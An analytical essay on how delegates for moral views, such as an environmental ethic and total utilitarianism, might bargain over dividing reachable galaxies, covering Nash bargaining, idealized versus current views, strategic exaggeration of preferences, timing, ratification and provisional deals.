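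The numbers come from choices between gambles. If adherents are indifferent between having a quarter of the galaxies for certain and an even chance of having all or none, then a quarter is worth half as much to them as the whole. Their delegate needs an answer like this for every deal under consideration, and the answers must be consistent.

Nash's formula needs a scale that measures how strongly each view prefers one outcome to another, including when the outcomes are uncertain. Few views as held have one. Nobody knows whether Catholics would prefer one priest for certain in a remote settlement or an even chance of three, and most Catholics have never considered it. Some views can't have such a scale even in principle, for example a view that ranks gambles by their worst possible result. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, who apply Nash's formula to moral uncertainty, assume that every theory has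 a suitable scale and say they don't know how to adapt the formula to theories that lack one. So someone has to complete the scale even for a delegate who is supposed to represent a view as held. This is a small step towards idealizing the view, though an economist might call it regularisation.

Using only rankings would avoid this, but rankings leave out how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. An environmentalist who would be nearly content with ten galaxies and one who values every galaxy equally both rank more galaxies above fewer. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that when two parties have infinitely many possible deals, the only rules based solely on rankings either let one party dictate or declare every negotiation a failure. More reasonable rules exist when the parties choose from a short list.

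### Three descriptions of one view

Let A be an environmental ethic and B total utilitarianism. Their delegates have equal weight and must divide one unit, which stands for all the galaxies humanity can reach. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. B is linear, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good. An idealizer might describe A as satisfied by the first 1 percent, as linear, or as something in between, such as valuing its share at the square root of that share.

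If a 1 percent share fully satisfies A, the delegates should give it exactly that. This takes A from no satisfaction to full satisfaction and takes almost nothing from B, while a larger share would hurt B without helping A. If A's satisfaction is linear in its share, the best deal is an equal split, which maximizes the product of the two shares. If A's satisfaction is the square root of its share, the best deal gives A a third. The product of A's and B's satisfaction is then 0.385, compared with 0.375 if A gets a quarter and 0.354 if it gets half.

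| Description of A | A's share | A's satisfaction | B's share and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by 1% | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| Square root of its share | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The easily satisfied view gets the least because its delegate has the most to lose if the bargain fails. Holding out for a second 1 percent would risk everything the adherents want in order to gain something they don't need. Other formulas give similar shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Under this rule, the square-root view gets 38 percent instead of 33, the linear view still gets half, and the easily satisfied view gets just under 1 percent. In this example, A's share depends far more on how A is described than on which rule is used.

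The description also determines how much A's weight matters. If A is linear, its delegate's share of the galaxies equals its weight. If 1 percent of the galaxies satisfies A, the delegate gets that 1 percent with any weight above 1 percent. The dispute over whether to count adherents by their present or reflected beliefs therefore matters a great deal for linear views but hardly at all for easily satisfied ones.

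B's adherents would prefer the other side to represent A as it is currently held. Living environmentalists have no reason to object, because they get everything they want. If reflection would make them linear, though, their later selves will have 1 percent of the galaxies instead of half, and the other 49 percent will have gone to B. Mistaking an easily satisfied view for a linear one transfers the same amount from B to people who have no use for it, and B loses nearly half of what it could have had.

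A linear delegate can even leave present-day environmentalists with nothing they value. Suppose the 1 percent they care about consists of Earth and the nearby planets that have life. A's linear delegate values those planets no more than any others, so it should accept if B's delegate offers 51 percent of the galaxies on condition that B gets all of them. The environmentalists' side would then have more than half of the universe, without any of the planets they care about.

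Reflection can also change what failure is worth to each side. Suppose that if the talks fail, the two sides get in each other's way and 40 percent of the galaxies stay unsettled. This is worth nothing to A, the environmentalists, if they care only about living planets. But if reflection leads them to value barren planets for being untouched, failure is worth 0.4 to A and still nothing to B. The product is then (A's share − 0.4) × B's share, which is largest when A gets 70 percent of the galaxies. A's share rises from 50 to 70 percent only because failure is now worth something to A.

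### Claiming to want more

A delegate can gain by saying that the "true" or "fully reflected" version of a view is linear. Economists have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which parties lie about their own preferences to an arbitrator who applies Nash's formula. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating its tariffs with the European Union. In the galaxies version of the problem, A's share depends on both sides' claims as follows.

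| | B claims to be linear | B claims a square-root scale |
|---|---|---|
| A claims to be linear | 50% | 67% |
| A claims a square-root scale | 33% | 50% |

A's and B's delegates each do better by claiming to be linear, whatever the other claims. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that this holds generally when two parties divide a single good. If each party may claim only a scale on which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, its best claim is the linear one whatever the other does, and they divide the good equally.

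Once both delegates exaggerate, the formula gives the same result for every pair of views, whatever the views are really like, and B loses the 99 percent that an easily satisfied A would have left it. The environmentalists would gain nothing from exaggerating, since 1 percent is enough for them. Their delegate might do it anyway, perhaps because an organisation that manages half the galaxies is grander than one that manages a hundredth of them, or as insurance in case reflection later makes the adherents want more. A square-root view would gain, because exaggeration raises its satisfaction from 58 percent under honest reporting to 71 percent.

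The result depends on ruling out claims more extreme than the linear one. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, asks why someone willing to lie would stop at a linear claim. An environmentalist delegate could say that only unbroken wilderness has much value, so that half the galaxies are worth far less than half as much as all of them. In Gómez's model, if such claims leave no room for a normal compromise, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

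There is then no single best lie, and any efficient division can result as long as both parties truly find it at least as good as the coin toss. One of Gómez's examples works out like a division between A, who has square-root utility, and B, who has linear utility. A's share can be anywhere from 25 to 50 percent, compared with 33 percent if both are honest. The first side to commit credibly to a claim has the advantage, so if B's delegate commits first, A can end up with only 25 percent. In a bargain between idealized views, every tradition therefore has a reason to be the first to publish an ambitious account of the view it would hold on reflection.

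### When there is more than one thing to divide

Exaggeration can do less damage when the parties want different things. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, the economist Joel Sobel (1981; not the philosopher David Sobel, who criticised ideal advisors) studied two parties who divide several goods and can lie about which they prefer. He compared the results with those of a market where both have the same amount of money to spend. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, he proved that any division this market could produce from the parties' true preferences is also a stable result of lying, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its claim alone.

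Suppose there are equal quantities of living and barren planets. The environmentalists care three times as much about living planets as barren ones, and the utilitarians care three times as much about barren planets, where they can build what they like. With equal budgets and equal prices, the environmentalists buy all the living planets and the utilitarians all the barren ones, so each side is 75 percent satisfied. In the corresponding bargain, both delegates falsely claim to value the two kinds equally, in line with the market prices. These claims make many divisions look equally good to the arbitrator, and the delegates' own proposals can break the tie in favour of the division both sides want.

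This is only partly reassuring. Sobel showed that the fair market division is one possible result, but not that it is the only one, and according to Gómez he also found plausible stable results in which the parties don't make linear claims. Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) extended Sobel's market result to any number of parties. With more than two parties, the converse, that stable results with linear claims always match such a market, requires assuming that each party prefers having some of everything to having none of something. An ethic devoted entirely to living planets would not have that preference.

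Kıbrıs also studied public goods, which everyone shares. For these, the converse can fail even with two parties, unless the parties meet this assumption. On many moral views, the future is a public good. An environmentalist, for example, may care about forests on every planet, including planets that belong to utilitarians. The reassuring results are therefore least secure for views concerned with everyone's conduct.

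In these models, each party has true preferences, which it knows and may hide. A delegate who describes a deeply idealized view may have no true preferences to hide, because reflection may not lead to a single view. Choosing the linear version is then not lying, but the delegate has just as strong an incentive to choose it.

The organisers could test a delegate's claim that the environmentalists' values are linear by offering the environmentalists a gamble. If their values are linear, an even chance of all the galaxies or none is exactly as good as half the galaxies for certain. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves discuss James, who is unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals and wants to split his money. They doubt that people like James would be just as happy to flip a coin for the whole sum, which suggests that these people either don't have linear values or want something besides the best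 expected result. Likewise, if the environmentalists refuse the gamble, the linear description doesn't fit their present view. It might still fit the view they would reach after long reflection, so the test can expose a delegate who exaggerates the view its adherents now hold, but not one who claims to speak for its idealized version.

Another option is to remove the reward for exaggerating. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) examines a version of bargaining within one person in which each theory first receives a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it. If A and B each started with half the galaxies, failure to agree would leave each with its half. One could gain a galaxy only if the other lost it, so neither delegate could get a larger share by claiming to be linear. The drawback is that an easily satisfied A would hold 49 percent it doesn't need, and a linear B would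 have to hope for a gift or find something to offer in return.

### Bargaining early or late

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to expect more linear views in the future. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might plausibly lead more people to adopt them. Very rich people may also satisfy their other wishes and spend what is left on those that are hardest to satisfy, which could be selfish, such as wanting more and more shrines to themselves. The first reason is a conjecture, and some people might conclude on reflection that distant galaxies don't matter to them. But if the first reason holds, idealizing views before a bargain will tend to leave less to gain from trade. In the example, A's satisfaction falls from 100 to 50 percent and B's from 99 to 50 percent.

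Linear views can still gain from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which satisfy two views with the same resources. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could found a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe a similar case in which two theories each have a favourite option that is worthless to the other, and a third option gives each theory 70 percent of the value of its favourite. The formula picks the third option for any weights from 30 to 70 percent, whereas dividing the resources equally would give each theory only 50 percent. But hybrids require views that are somewhat flexible about what is best. If reflection makes each view very exact about which experiences or landscapes are best, Moorhouse and MacAskill think any compromise is unlikely to do much better than dividing the resources.

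When a bargain happens can change its outcome even if nobody's values change. Suppose the environmentalists place 90 percent of their total value on the first 1 percent of the galaxies, where the living planets are, and spread the other 10 percent evenly over the rest. If they bargain with the utilitarians while the living planets are still at stake, they get only that 1 percent, because holding out for more would risk what matters most to them. If they bargain after securing the living planets, only the other 99 percent of the galaxies is in dispute. Both sides value those galaxies in proportion to how many they get, so they split them equally, and the environmentalists end up with 50.5 percent of all the galaxies. Waiting raises the environmentalists' satisfaction from 90 to 95 percent and halves the utilitarians' share.

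Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about people who are now poor and will later be rich. They also suggest giving easily satisfied views a small share of all resources, which would be enough for a near-best future by those views' standards. The example shows, however, that if the organisers hand out these shares first and treat them as secure, the representatives of any view with even a weak linear preference for more resources will bargain much harder over the rest. The total given to these views stays small only if the recipients accept the shares as a final settlement.

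### Who reflects, who bargains and who approves

The organisers must also decide whether reflection comes before the bargaining, after it or as part of it. These arrangements differ most in what happens when living adherents reject a deal a delegate has accepted for them.

| Arrangement | Who negotiates | If adherents reject the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Idealize, then bargain | Delegates for idealized views | It stands |
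| Bargain now over how to reflect | Delegates for views as held | It stands, because they accepted the method |
| Idealized delegates bargain, adherents ratify | Delegates for idealized views | It falls, and a fallback applies |
| Provisional deals | Delegates for views as they are at each date | It stands until the next review |

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, discusses the simplest order, which Muehlhauser and Williamson cite, in which people's views are fully extrapolated before they negotiate the goals of a superintelligent AI. This avoids deals that rest on mistakes and prevents any party from exploiting another's ignorance. But living adherents have no part in the process after it starts. If the linear delegate trades away the living planets and environmentalists protest, the answer is that they would approve on reflection.

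Whether the protest matters then depends on who has power. Nash's model assumes that any party can make the bargain fail by refusing to cooperate. When an idealized delegate signs a deal, the living environmentalists keep whatever power they have to refuse, such as by occupying a launch site or declining to hand over land. A deal between people may therefore collapse even though every delegate accepted it. An AI strong enough to carry out the deal could secure compliance without the adherents' cooperation, but that would not answer their protest. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Tarleton explains that CEV is meant to extrapolate people's volition once and act on the result.

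If the parties bargain now over how to reflect, they bargain with their current views. The delegates might agree on how long people will reflect, who will advise them, and how to divide the galaxies afterwards. An environmentalist who dislikes the result can hardly complain that she wasn't consulted. But bargaining first also lets present adherents trade away what their later selves would want. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that reflection would make the environmentalists linear. If everyone waits, the utilitarians can expect 79 percent of the galaxies on average (0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 50), but a deal today would give them 99 percent. They would therefore give up almost a fifth of the galaxies to prevent the reflection. The environmentalists, who think 1 percent is enough, might agree not to reflect in exchange for a second 1 percent as a safety margin. If their descendants came to regret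 this, the utilitarians could reply that the environmentalists received what they wanted at the time.

Ratification lets the actual adherents vote on the deal their idealized delegates have agreed to, which gives them a veto. Some vetoes are easy to satisfy. If actual environmentalists will accept any deal that protects the living planets, their linear delegate can include those planets in A's half without making A worse off, since a linear view values all planets equally. The veto is much harder to satisfy if adherents object to what the other side will do with its own half. For example, environmentalists might refuse any deal that lets utilitarians take a barren planet apart, and the utilitarians would then have to give up most of their plans.

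Vetoes will probably be common if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, many people would refuse to be guided by their idealized selves. If ten views must all ratify and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them will is only 35 percent. The political scientist Robert Putnam observed in 1988 that a negotiator whose public is hard to please can get better terms because the other side knows that a worse offer would fail at home. Traditions with stubborn members would therefore do better than more accommodating traditions.

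What happens after a rejection matters more than the vote itself. Suppose the organisers worry that a single no could leave everyone with nothing, so they announce that after a rejection the deal between the views as held will apply, with 1 percent for A and 99 percent for B. This precaution undoes the idealization. When two linear views divide a fixed amount, one can gain only what the other loses, so neither will accept less than the fallback gives it. B's delegate will refuse to go below 99 percent, and the linear A will get 1 percent however long its adherents have reflected. Any fallback that hands out all the galaxies becomes the deal in this way. If rejection leaves everyone with nothing, the idealized delegates will agree on half each, but both sides risk getting nothing if the vote goes wrong.

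A compromise is to make the fallback wasteful but not disastrous. If rejection gave A 1 percent and B 49, with the other half left unused, the delegates would share the unused half equally, and the deal would be 26 percent for A and 74 for B. Environmentalists who voted no would keep the living planets. The organisers would still set the terms by choosing the fallback, so supporters of rival views would probably fight over it as hard as they would have fought over the deal.

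### Deals that reopen

Adherents lose least by rejecting a deal if it is provisional. The environmentalists could take their 1 percent now, and the parties could meet again every century to revise the deal as their views change. If a delegate misjudges what the adherents want, the mistake lasts only until the next meeting. The other side bears more of the risk, because utilitarians who start building in a galaxy may have to give it back. They would have reason to use up as much as possible between meetings, so the organisers would have to keep some galaxies untouched for later rounds. Each tradition would also gain by teaching its members to want more before the next meeting.

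Making deals one at a time also misses trades across subjects. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves imagine Jenny, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality and faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving the money to homeless people.

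If Jenny applies Nash's formula to each decision separately, she flips a coin both times, and each theory scores 0 on average on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats the two decisions as one, she lets two die and funds the research, and each theory scores 9. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves consider it a flaw in the formula that the answer depends on how she groups her decisions. This is one reason they tentatively prefer that she handle moral uncertainty by choosing the option with the highest average value across the theories. Each round of provisional deals should therefore cover as many subjects as possible. The parties also need some way to trade between rounds, such as making a concession now in return for a larger one in a hundred years.

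The parties could try to get the benefits of both approaches with one deal that sets terms for each way their views might change. It might give the environmentalists 1 percent if their view stays as it is and 30 percent if it becomes linear, which the utilitarians might accept in return for permission to start building at once. But this would give the environmentalists a reason to become linear, or to claim that they had, and the parties would need an idealizer they both trusted to judge whether the change was real. The deal also couldn't set terms for a view that nobody can yet describe.

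Any of these deals may need enforcing. People may reject a deal made for their idealized view now, and they may later reject a deal made for the view they currently hold, when 1 percent no longer seems enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would let parties trade without trusting each other. Such a contract would also hold the environmentalists of a later century to terms their ancestors accepted before environmentalists wanted the rest of the galaxies. Even if the utilitarians had come to agree with them by then, the two sides might be unable to cancel the contract unless it included a clause letting them do so together.
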